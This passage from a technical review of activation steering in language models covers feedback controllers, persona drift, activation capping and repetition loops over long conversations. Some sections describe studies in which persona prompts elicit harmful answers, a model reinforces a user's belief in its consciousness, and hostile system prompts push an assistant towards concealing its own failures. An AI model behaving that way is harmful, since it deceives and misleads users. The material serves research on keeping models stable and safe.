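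These swings occur from layer to layer and end at the last layer. PID Steering computes its vectors from the training examples in advance, so the current text cannot change them, and it applies the same vectors at every token, as ordinary steering with fixed vectors does. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, call the result effectively open-loop because the vectors are computed in advance.

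Activation-LQR reacts to the live activation. At each layer, it applies a push proportional to the gap between the current alignment score and a target. The calculation that sets the controller's strength covers one token's passage through the layers and leaves out the effect of each generated token on the next input. Because the same controller runs again at every token, this effect creates a feedback loop between tokens that the method's error bounds do not cover.

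### Feedback over time in robots

In a robot, the effect of an action is visible outside the model. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. The model starts fresh at each time step, but the arm's position carries over. The controller measures the arm's height or speed, compares it with a target, and adjusts the activations of ten neurons using the same three terms as PID Steering, with the integral term adding up errors over time rather than across layers.

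The unsteered model completed 71.4% of simulated tasks on average. Strong fixed steering, with the neurons held at their highest setting, reduced success to 27.4% when the aim was a higher arm and 1.8% when it was a faster one. With the feedback controller, success was 71% and 72.5%, respectively.

However, the feedback controller hardly changed the movement. The measure of how long and how far the arm stayed above a set height rose by only about 1–2% in each of the four task groups. Average speed increased slightly in two groups and fell in the other two. Much of the preserved success may come from steering less.

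Babu and colleagues give oscillation as a reason for using feedback and include the derivative term to suppress it. But they measure height, speed and task success, none of which shows whether the arm oscillated. Their robot results therefore support adjusting the steering strength over time, but don't show that feedback suppresses oscillation.

### Has anyone seen it happen?

No published experiment appears to have recorded a language model's steering oscillating from token to token in ordinary text generation because the steering rule was reacting to its own effect, though two studies come close.

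In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics while they answered questions. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability and steered towards body positions, it began by describing standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering was still on. The model restarted 7.4% of its steered answers, and restarting improved about half of those. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered trials. Smaller models rarely restarted under steering.

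The off-topic text seems to trigger the correction. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of such an answer, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the matching steered runs. The correction moves the text away from the steering target, but the steering strength was constant and the study does not show a repeating cycle. A feedback gate could create one. After the model corrected itself, the alignment score would fall, the gate would steer harder, and the text might go off topic again.

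*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) reports repeating cycles, though with an unusual way of generating text. At each step, the model receives the average of all possible next tokens' input vectors, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the vector of one chosen token. Each new average replaces the previous one after a fixed prompt. In one set of runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Jones added a constant vector 6–8% as long as a typical residual-stream vector and varied the steering strength and the sampling temperature, which controls how evenly probability spreads over tokens. About 65% of the settings led to repeating loops of text, some only two tokens long. Another 30% were chaotic, meaning the text never settled into a loop and tiny differences grew.

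The steering in these runs did not react to anything, and Jones also found chaos without steering, so the cycles come from the model's own feedback. They still matter for the argument that adding a fixed vector should be safe, because that argument assumes that steering leaves carry-over unchanged. In Jones's system, steering changes which words compete for probability, and this alone multiplied the growth of small differences by about 2.2 per step in one sample of chaotic runs. These figures do not apply directly to ordinary generation, which picks definite words and keeps a growing context.

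A direct search for oscillation could use the same kind of control as the test for an unstable varying strength. A researcher would record a live gate's mode at every token, then replay that schedule while generating a new answer to the same prompt. If, across many prompts, the alignment score swings regularly only under the live gate, the feedback is causing the oscillation.

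## Drift in the steering's effect and in what a direction means

Steering can also go wrong without any swings. If the emotional support vector no longer produces kind replies late in a conversation, any of three changes could be responsible:

- *Fading*: the vector still pushes towards kindness, but each push has less effect.
- *Moving behaviour*: the push works as well as before, but the unsteered model has become curter, so the steered reply is curter too.
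- *Changed meaning*: at this point in the conversation, the direction no longer corresponds to kindness.

In the carry-over model, the response g falls when the steering's effect fades, and the resting level shifts when the language model's behaviour drifts. If the meaning of the steering direction changes, the alignment score loses its link to the text, and the carry-over model depends on that link.

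### Telling the three apart

To separate these changes, a researcher needs more than a single steered transcript. The researcher has to ask the same question early and late in the conversation, with steering on and off, and have a judge rate the replies from the text alone.

| Change | Unsteered rating | Gain from steering | Rating at a given alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | same | smaller | same |
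| Moving behaviour | different | same | same |
| Changed meaning | may stay the same | may shrink or reverse | different |

Asking the question must not disturb the conversation. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copy the conversation at a chosen point, ask the question only in the copy and then discard it. They also ask the question after meaningless filler text that matches the conversation's length and turn structure, which separates the effect of the conversation's content from the effect of its length. They studied unsteered models, but a researcher could make a second copy in the same way and steer it.

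The question also has to stay the same because a vector's effect depends on the topic. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variation in steering directions to concepts taking different forms in different contexts. If the daughter goes back to asking about the script, the support vector might therefore seem to fade only because the topic has changed.

### Fading over ten turns

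The clearest measurements of fading come from a ten-turn test in *DIAL*. The researchers chose concepts that were not in the training data and, for each one, gave Gemma-2-9B ten requests in a single conversation. They compared DIAL with a written instruction and with a fine-tuned adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes the concept as a line of text. In the main test, the instruction and the adapter's line appeared only in the first turn, while DIAL steered every token.

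| Concept score (0 to 2) | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Turn 10, concept restated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.62 (with the written instruction) |
| Written instruction | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.35 |

The unsteered model scored 0.16 at turn 10, so the instruction and the adapter had lost almost all their effect. DIAL still scored 0.53 higher than the unsteered model. If the unsteered model also scored 0.16 at turn 1, DIAL had lost about 60% of its effect by turn 10. Nearly half of DIAL's decline came between the first two turns, so a two-turn test would have revealed much of it.

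Restating the instruction every turn worked much better than DIAL alone, with a concept score of 1.27 compared with 0.69, and combining the two worked best. DIAL's advantage in the main test therefore depends on giving the instruction only once, though developers can easily repeat it.

The paper also gives an overall score, the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, fluency and following the request. At turn 10, it was 0.75 for DIAL, 0.25 for the single instruction and 0.16 for the adapter. When the concept was restated every turn, the scores were 1.47 for the combination, 1.34 for the instruction and 1.36 for the adapter.

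A common explanation for fading instructions is that they receive a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that proposed this explanation after finding significant drift within eight rounds. Steering every token avoids this problem, but DIAL's effect still faded.

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports that steered personas also weaken as the dialogue gets longer, and attributes this to fixed persona vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, because DIAL computes a new direction and size for its edit at every token, using the instruction, the current activation and the last 16 edited activations.

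DIAL's single-turn training is a more likely cause. When the researchers put one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests, the overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns. They did not change the method's design, so the original version probably faded because it had learned to steer only in short contexts.

Researchers usually extract ordinary steering vectors from short examples too, but these vectors don't necessarily fade. In tests by Liu and colleagues, CAA held its target style about equally well after 8,000 and 24,000 tokens of text in the opposite style.

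### When the unsteered model changes

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tracked how far a model moves from its default persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation in its default persona minus the average across the characters. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its default persona.

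Other language models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The projection stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing. In all three models, it fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The daughter's message about guilt is the kind of emotional disclosure that lowered the projection.

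However, this may be mostly a response to each new user message rather than a gradual drift. An embedding of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. In the carry-over model, each message would mostly set a new resting level, and little would carry over between turns. Earlier turns could still have some effect through the user's message, since the user is responding to the conversation so far.

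The movement can also reverse without steering. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped. After several requests for practical explanations, the projection returned to the normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request about half the time.

Ding and colleagues found that most models answered less like their usual assistant selves during real coding sessions, which sometimes ran to thousands of steps. They interrupted one long session with personal questions, such as which programming language the model liked best, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. For 17 of 23 models, scores were at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after filler of the same length. The gap often existed at the earliest point they measured and did not grow steadily. Shuffled text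 from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the change did not depend on that session's history.

Coding therefore changed the models' manner in this study but barely moved the projection in Lu and colleagues' study. The results may not conflict, because this study rated answers to personal questions after long sessions, while Lu and colleagues measured activations during short coding conversations. Neither study took both measurements on the same text.

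### Activation capping

To keep a model near its default persona, Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*, which sets a minimum projection τ:

h' = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. If the projection h · v is below τ, the edit raises it to exactly τ; otherwise, the activation h stays the same. For example, with v = (2, 1, 2)/3 and h = (1, 4, 0), the projection is 2. If τ = 3, the edit adds v once, giving about (1.67, 4.33, 0.67). Unlike the target rule of Herbster and colleagues, this edit has no jump at the boundary that could cause chattering.

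They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 responses, some in the default role and some in character. That threshold was close to the average projection for ordinary assistant replies. Capping worked best on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all middle to later layers.

They tested capping on 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a prompt telling the model to adopt a persona likely to answer it. They report that capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. A newsletter article, *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, reports a smaller reduction of about half for each model, from 83% to 41% for Qwen and from 65% to 33% for Llama.

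The evidence on drift over a conversation comes from a few case studies, because these prompts don't test it. In the case studies, the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model replied, "You're touching the edges of something real", while the capped model did not reinforce the belief. Replaying the messages makes the replies easier to compare, but it doesn't show how the user would have responded to the capped model.

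The projection is also an imperfect guide to harm. Across 2,750 opening exchanges, its correlation with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52 in size, so it explained only about 15–27% of the variation. The angel and demon personas were similarly far from the assistant persona, so a rule based only on this projection can't distinguish them, even though the demon produced more harmful answers.

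### When a direction reverses

A direction's relationship to behaviour can also change within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, gave the model each question with both answers in turn, and recorded the activation at the answer. A classifier trained on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, supplied a direction for "factual". They then calculated

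margin = Σ (classifier score of the correct answer − classifier score of the wrong answer)

A positive margin means that correct answers look more factual along this direction, and a negative margin means that wrong answers do.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it two example answers made the margin negative. A direction for "ethical" also reversed. The directions might have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the truth, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data and fitted a more robust factuality direction.

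Even this direction reversed over longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions on the subject of the conversation but remained positive for general questions. The model's own answers changed in the same way:

| Share of correct answers | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
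|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness questions | 86.4% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras questions | 77.8% | not given | 0% |

Both conversations were existing text that the researchers replayed as if Gemma had written it, but repeating the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies gave similar results. The 12-billion-parameter version changed somewhat less, and the 4-billion version changed little. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have played a role.

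The changes could also be quick. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped depending on which side the model was arguing. A switching rule based on this direction could change mode at every message, even if steering had no effect on the text.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is adapting to a role rather than changing its underlying beliefs. Because the answers and the readings reversed together, the direction may always have tracked what the current character would assert. In that case, its meaning in the model stayed the same, and the label "factual" was wrong from the start. Either way, a rule that relies on the label will make the wrong choice.

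The study also tested steering, using a separate direction taken just before the answer. Steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer yes when there was no prior conversation, but more likely to answer no after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was roughly the same as with no conversation. Steering's effect can therefore reverse after a conversation but does not always do so, and the evidence comes from two unusual conversations. The study did not test vectors for caution or style.

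A steering vector may be a poor measure of a concept even in a short text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best direction for steering it in all six of its main comparisons. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports that steering changed the text much less than it changed the projection, even though the researchers measured the projection by having the unsteered model reread the text.

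### Can feedback correct drift?

A feedback gate can compensate for some drift, but only by controlling the quantity it measures, which in CLABS, the gate of Eshraghi and colleagues, is the alignment score. The table uses their linear model without noise and with the settings from the offset example in the previous section (φ = 0.6, g = 0.3, a setpoint of 0.75 and an unsteered level of 0). The table also includes a separate number for the behaviour in the text, which starts equal to the score. The last column keeps the share of steered tokens at its original 63%.

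| What changes | Tokens steered | Score | Behaviour with feedback | Behaviour without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Steering becomes half as effective | 83% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| The unsteered level falls by 0.5 | 95% | 0.21 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| The reading reverses | 100% | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| The effect of steering reverses | 100% | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.47 |
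| Both reverse | 63% | 0.47 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

When the behaviour fades or moves, the score falls and the gate steers more tokens, so feedback partly corrects the change. If the reading or the effect reverses, feedback makes the error worse. With a reversed reading, for example, cautious text gets a low caution score, so the gate adds more caution.

The response g is the product of the steering's effect on behaviour and the behaviour's effect on the score. If both effects change sign, the changes cancel in g, so the stability condition still holds and the score and the share of steered tokens look normal. However, the gate now maintains the opposite of the behaviour the developer wanted.

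The chakras conversation resembles this last case, since both the reading and the effect of steering reversed. The consciousness conversation resembles the case in which only the reading reversed. The comparison is loose because the researchers used different directions for reading and steering.

An assistant with several vectors may also switch incorrectly, because its switching rule may use these scores to choose the category. If the caution score reverses while the assistant plays a family friend who distrusts doctors, dismissive advice may score as cautious, and a rule that adds caution when the score is low may stay off. If the vector's effect has reversed too, switching it on would make the advice more dismissive. A longer dwell time would only keep the assistant in the wrong mode longer.

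Feedback is more reliable when it measures the outcome directly, as Babu and colleagues' robot controller does by measuring the arm's height. For text, a separate classifier could rate each finished sentence. It would make mistakes and react more slowly than a projection, but a change in the steered model's representations would not alter how it scored a given sentence. Eshraghi and colleagues used separate classifiers to evaluate their results, but their gate relied on the projection.

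Keeping the fast gate and checking it periodically takes less computation. For instance, at every tenth turn the code could copy the conversation, generate one reply with steering and one without, and have the classifier rate both. If the steered reply is no more cautious than the unsteered one, or the ratings don't match the alignment scores, the developer should fit the direction again using examples placed after a similar conversation.

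## Compounding over long answers and conversations

A steering vector can keep its effect and meaning while each reply reads a little worse than the last, eventually ruining the conversation. For example, the emotional support vector might keep producing kind but increasingly repetitive replies. Whether this counts as compounding depends on how much of the decline comes from length alone.

### Separating compounding from length

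Length can do a lot of damage by itself, as the unsteered passages in the experiments on Conrad's novel showed. A test for compounding therefore has to run the same conversation with and without steering and subtract one decline from the other:

excess decline per turn = (steered decline − unsteered decline) / number of turns

Suppose coherence falls from 90 to 60 over ten turns with steering and from 94 to 84 without it. The steered conversation loses 20 more points, or 2 more per turn. The 4-point gap at the start is simple over-steering and does not affect this result.

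The subtraction leaves one ambiguity. A long context might make the model more sensitive to steering even if the code had never edited any of the earlier tokens. Ruling this out takes four versions of the same late reply:

| Earlier replies | Current reply | Sources of damage |
|---|---|---|
| unsteered | unsteered | length |
| steered | unsteered | length and what the earlier steering left behind |
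| unsteered | steered | length and the current push |
| steered | steered | all of these |

Compounding is the difference between the last two rows, which have the same length and the same current push. Rebuilding the cache with steering off before the current reply would separate the damage caused by the earlier words from the damage caused by the cached edits. The two multi-turn tests described below cover only the conditions in the first and last rows.

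### How a repetition loop could form

Suppose the emotional support vector makes the assistant write "I can hear how heavy this is" twice in one reply. Both uses are in the context when the model writes the next reply, which makes a third use more likely, and the vector still raises the probability of the same words. A third use would then be part of the context for the reply after that.

A one-line model shows how far this could go. Let repetition be the share of a reply that repeats itself:

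next repetition = fresh repetition + c × current repetition

The fresh part is the repetition that steering would cause in a clean context, and c is the share of the last reply's repetition that the model copies. With 4% fresh repetition and c = 0.8, successive replies contain 4%, 7%, 10% and 12% repetition, eventually levelling off at 20%. An unsteered model with 1% fresh repetition and the same c would level off at 5%. Copying therefore widens the difference from 3 points to 15, although the vector and its strength stay the same. If c reaches 1, repetition keeps growing until the reply contains nothing else.

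### Twenty turns with one vector

Xenos and colleagues ran the longest of these tests, which had 20 turns per conversation, on Qwen3-8B. They used six opening requests for each of five concepts (textures, pharmaceutical regulation, negative criticism of art, mathematics, and islands and other places), giving 30 conversations per method. After the first reply, the user sent 19 fixed follow-ups that suit any subject and refer back to what the assistant has said. The cache stayed in place between turns, and a conversation could contain up to 6,000 steered output tokens.

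The settings came from cross-validation on the first reply. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, where a fluency of 0 means incomprehensible or repetitive text. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and the last three.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |
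| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| CAA | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| RepE | 30 → 34 | 39 → 6 | 15 → 2 |
| PCA | 9 → 4 | 100 → 100 | 9 → 4 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| CCS | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |

CCS (Contrastive Covariance Steering) is the paper's own method. RepE and PCA also add a single vector but compute it from the main directions of variation in the examples. Linear-AcT adjusts each coordinate so that undesired activations match the distribution of desired ones.

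Unsteered replies stayed fluent throughout, so CAA's entire 52-point fall in fluency, about 3 points per turn, counts as excess decline. Xenos and colleagues attribute the fall to repetition loops. RepE lost fewer points only because its fluency started lower. CAA and RepE each lost at least 80% of their fluent replies, compared with 15% for CCS and 8% for Linear-AcT.

The system prompt failed in the opposite way, as its effect faded. Its replies stayed perfectly readable but mentioned the concept less often as the conversations went on. CCS finished ahead, at 80% against 71%, but with only 30 conversations, a 9-point lead is weak evidence that it works better.

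Some details of the set-up probably made loops more likely. The model always picked the most probable next token, with no penalty for repetition, so once a loop started, nothing random could break it. These settings can't have caused the collapse alone, because the unsteered model stayed fluent under them. The follow-ups also kept sending the model back to its earlier replies, whereas a real user who got the same sentence five times would complain or change the subject.

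The scoring could also hide some of the unsteered decline, because a reply that slips from 2 to 1 still counts as fluent. The judge's fluency ratings for single replies also correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.19), partly because the humans gave most replies the top score. Neither problem could plausibly explain the fall from 65% to 13%.

Two different patterns could produce these averages. Every CAA conversation may have worsened gradually, or conversations may have collapsed one at a time and never recovered. In the second case, a constant 9% chance per turn of falling into a permanent loop would reduce the fluent share from 65% to 13% over the 17 turns between the two averages. For CCS, a 1% chance per turn would be enough to explain the decline. The risk per turn would then not grow with the number of earlier edits, and the fluent share would fall only because broken conversations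 stay broken.

Plotting the 30 conversations separately would show whether they collapse suddenly or decline gradually. Sudden collapses would need a check that detects the first broken reply and regenerates it, while a gradual decline would need weaker steering or a better vector.

### Honesty and compassion over several turns

Herbster and colleagues ran shorter conversations on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and used measures that can detect repetition before the text becomes unreadable. Hostile system prompts again pushed the assistant towards concealment or dismissiveness. They steered every token, including those in the prompt, and used an unsteered copy of the model to play the user.

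The honesty set had 20 scenarios with 5 turns each. In each scenario, the assistant was responsible for a failure with several parts, such as publishing a live access key, and the user asked about one part per turn. The compassion set had 40 10-turn conversations with a user in emotional distress. Herbster and colleagues took the steering strengths from tests on single replies.

One measure counts the sentences that closely match one from an earlier turn, and another counts the 4-grams (runs of four words) that have already appeared. Both counts rise as the history grows, even without steering, so the plots include the unsteered model for comparison. A third measure counts the 4-grams repeated within a single reply.

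In the honesty set, the assistant stayed honest and coherent for five turns under a fixed strength, the target rule and the mirror rule, with results close to those of a model given an honest prompt. Less than 5% of the 4-grams within a reply were repeats. Repetition across turns was still highest with the fixed strength, and it stayed near the unsteered level with the mirror rule.

The compassion set separated the methods more clearly:

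| Method | Coherence of single replies | Coherence over ten turns | 4-grams repeated within a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 87 | declines | about 4%, rising to 18% by turn 9 |
| Target rule | 91 | holds | rises modestly |
| Mirror rule | 95 | holds | stable |

All three methods kept the assistant compassionate, but the text got worse when the steering strength was fixed. The one-line model with c = 0.8 reproduces the rise from 4% to about 18%, but many other curves would fit those two points equally well.

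Under the fixed strength, the alignment score was far above normal from the first turn and stayed at about the same level, while repetition within a reply more than quadrupled. The activations were therefore not moving further along the steering vector with each turn. Something else in the conversation was making the same displacement more harmful, most likely the earlier replies.

The difference in compounding between the compassion and honesty sets could come from the conversations rather than the vectors. The honesty conversations were half as long, and each turn brought a new question with new facts to report. A model is far more likely to reuse its own phrases when it comforts someone for ten turns.

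### A strength that was too high from the start

The simplest explanation is that CAA's steering strength was already too high for the first reply, as its low early fluency suggests. In the single-reply tests of Xenos and colleagues, the best CAA strengths for these five concepts were 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, as a fraction of the size of the token's residual stream activation. The best CCS strengths were 0.5 to 0.7. If the long test used the same values, CAA was often adding a vector about as large as the activation it was added to.

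The compassion set is also consistent with this explanation, since the method with the least coherent single replies later produced the most repetition. The fixed strength also worked best at layer 29, close to the layers beyond 30 where high strengths severely reduced coherence.

But over-steering alone would make replies equally bad throughout, and these got worse. It also doesn't explain the honesty set, where the fixed strength and the mirror rule started with the same coherence, 89, but the fixed strength still produced more repetition. The size of the push isn't decisive either. PCA's best strengths were between 0.7 and 1.0 for four of the five concepts, and its replies were fluent for all 20 turns, although they hardly ever expressed the concept.

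High strength may matter mainly because it leaves no margin for error. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the strength at which a concept first appeared in the answers to different prompts. They compared this with the change in activations that an instruction to express the concept would cause for each prompt. Prompts with similar changes did not respond at similar strengths (correlation −0.03), so the strength at which one prompt responds is a poor guide to the strength at which another will.

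If the breaking point varies unpredictably between replies, a steering strength tuned on the first reply will sometimes be too high for a later one. With a 5% risk per turn, 64% of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one broken reply, and a loop could carry the damage into every later turn.

### Too many edited tokens

Damage could also build up because more and more of the context consists of edited tokens. Gao and colleagues provide some relevant numbers. For two small models, they looked for the highest useful strength when steering different sets of tokens:

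| Steered tokens | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Each "maximum strength" in the table is the smallest strength at which most outputs were corrupted, so it is not a safe limit. Later experiments used it as the top of their range. The values are rough, and the outputs had at most 32 tokens, so the table gives almost no evidence about what happens after the first sentence or two.

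Steering every output token, however, broke the text at the same strength as steering one prompt token, while steering the whole prompt broke it at a tenth of that strength or less. The number of edits alone therefore doesn't explain when the text breaks. It seems to matter more whether the edits reach text that the rest of the answer depends on.

In a conversation, each of the assistant's replies becomes part of the prompt for later replies. A steering strength that is safe for output after an unsteered prompt may therefore be too high once most of the prompt has been steered. The highest safe strength probably wouldn't fall all the way from 50 to 3, because output-only steering leaves each new user message unsteered.

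However, this explanation predicts the wrong timing. If the opening request is 50 tokens, each follow-up is 20 and each reply is 300, and only the replies are edited, then edited tokens make up 81% of the context when the second reply begins and 93% when the twentieth begins. Since attention takes a weighted average, the damage from cached edits should mostly appear by the second or third reply and then level off.

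A growing share of edited tokens can't explain why repetition rose on the compassion set. The code edited every token there, including the prompt, so the edited share was 100% from the start. The cache may still contribute, because attention in real models departs somewhat from a simple average.

Steering fewer tokens seems to help. In *VERS*, sparse edits at paragraph breaks caused no build-up over 50 paragraphs, even though the vectors were large. On a much smaller scale, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, steered the tense of single sentences. When the model had to repeat "It is snowing", steering towards the past just before the verb gave "It was snowing", while steering throughout the sentence gave "It was a day". They report that late or extended steering can change the topic or break the text.

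They based that comparison on a handful of sentences examined by hand. In their larger tests, they steered at every step of generation, and 94–96% of freely generated sentences took the intended tense without degenerating. Steering at every step can evidently be harmless over a single sentence.

### Activations outside their usual range

The layers above the edit learned to process the activations that occur in ordinary text. A large push can produce activations unlike any of those, and the layers may then handle them badly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, call this *validity decay*. They assume that ordinary activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and that the model becomes less reliable as steering moves away from it:

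validity = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

m is the steering strength, and m₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the surface. L and p set how far the activation can go before validity falls and how steeply it falls after that.

To test this, Xu and colleagues wrote pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the target concept and one expressing its opposite. They measured how likely the model was to produce each answer at different steering strengths. The balance between the two probabilities measures the model's preference for the concept, and their combined probability measures its *utility*, meaning its ability to write a valid answer. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, utility was highest near zero strength, fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, and then levelled off. The formula typically accounted for more than 97% of the variation in these curves.

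The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula has separate parameters for positive and negative strengths and can match many curves of this general shape. The utility measure is also narrow, because it falls even when steering leads the model to a third answer that is just as good.

Compounding depends on the earlier text, unlike validity decay, which depends on the steering strength. Xu and colleagues scored fixed answers, so one bad word could not lead to worse ones. They leave multi-turn use and changing strengths for later work. Their result explains why steering does damage, but it explains a growing decline only if the conversation also moves the starting point.

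Degenerate text might move activations away from their usual range. Suppose validity is 1 / (1 + d²/4), where d is the distance from that range. A push of 1 from an ordinary activation lowers validity from 1 to 0.8. If a repetitive context has already moved the activation by 1 in the same direction, the same push lowers validity from 0.8 to 0.5, a drop of 0.3 instead of 0.2. Because the alignment score in the compassion set is flat, any such movement would have to be mostly in directions other than the steering vector.

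The direction of the steering vector also affects how soon the text breaks down. For each prompt, Gao and colleagues split the vector into a part that points towards an answer with the concept and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part made the concept appear at lower strengths but also corrupted the text sooner, and outputs were most stable when they removed it. The filtering in CCS does something related, which may be why CCS needs less strength and lasts longer than CAA. PCA's fluent replies are also consistent with this, since its vector follows directions in which ordinary examples already vary.

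The results suggest that strong steering in a poor direction starts the damage and that the repetitive text then sustains it. The second claim is inferred from timing, because nobody has yet replaced the repetitive replies with clean ones while leaving the steering on. If that restored fluency, the text would be the cause; otherwise, the cached edits or the length of the context would be more likely causes.

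### What a fixed vector implies about switching

Both multi-turn tests keep one vector in place for the whole conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about switching. Their failures are more likely to apply to switching than their successes. If the technical vector breaks down after 15 consecutive replies, an assistant that spends 15 consecutive replies on the script will break down too, however well it switches at other times. But an assistant with three vectors that each work for 20 turns alone may still fail when it alternates among them, because none of the tests started a vector on text generated under a different one.

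Switching could relieve the damage in several ways. A change of vector favours different words and often comes with a change of subject, and either can interrupt a loop. Turns without steering add clean text to the context. The cached edits also stop pointing the same way. If two equally strong vectors are each active half the time, the length of their average is

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

times the length of either one, where ρ is the cosine between them. That is 71% for unrelated vectors and 52% for a cosine of −0.45, but 89% for a cosine of 0.6, so alternating between caution and support might relieve very little. The push on the current token doesn't shrink at all.

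A fair test would compare three 20-turn conversations: one with a single vector applied throughout, one with two vectors alternating by turn, and one with a single vector applied every other turn. If the second and third remained equally stable, the benefit would come from pausing each vector between uses. If only the second remained stable, the change of direction would matter.

Switching could also make things worse. A developer who mistakes the lag after a switch for weak steering and raises the strength uses up the remaining margin. Broken text also stays in the conversation after a switch. If the walkthrough of the script has already started repeating the same command, that repetition is still in the context when the caution vector is switched on. When the daughter then asks about the second dose, the assistant may give the right warning four times and never get to the phone number she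 needs.
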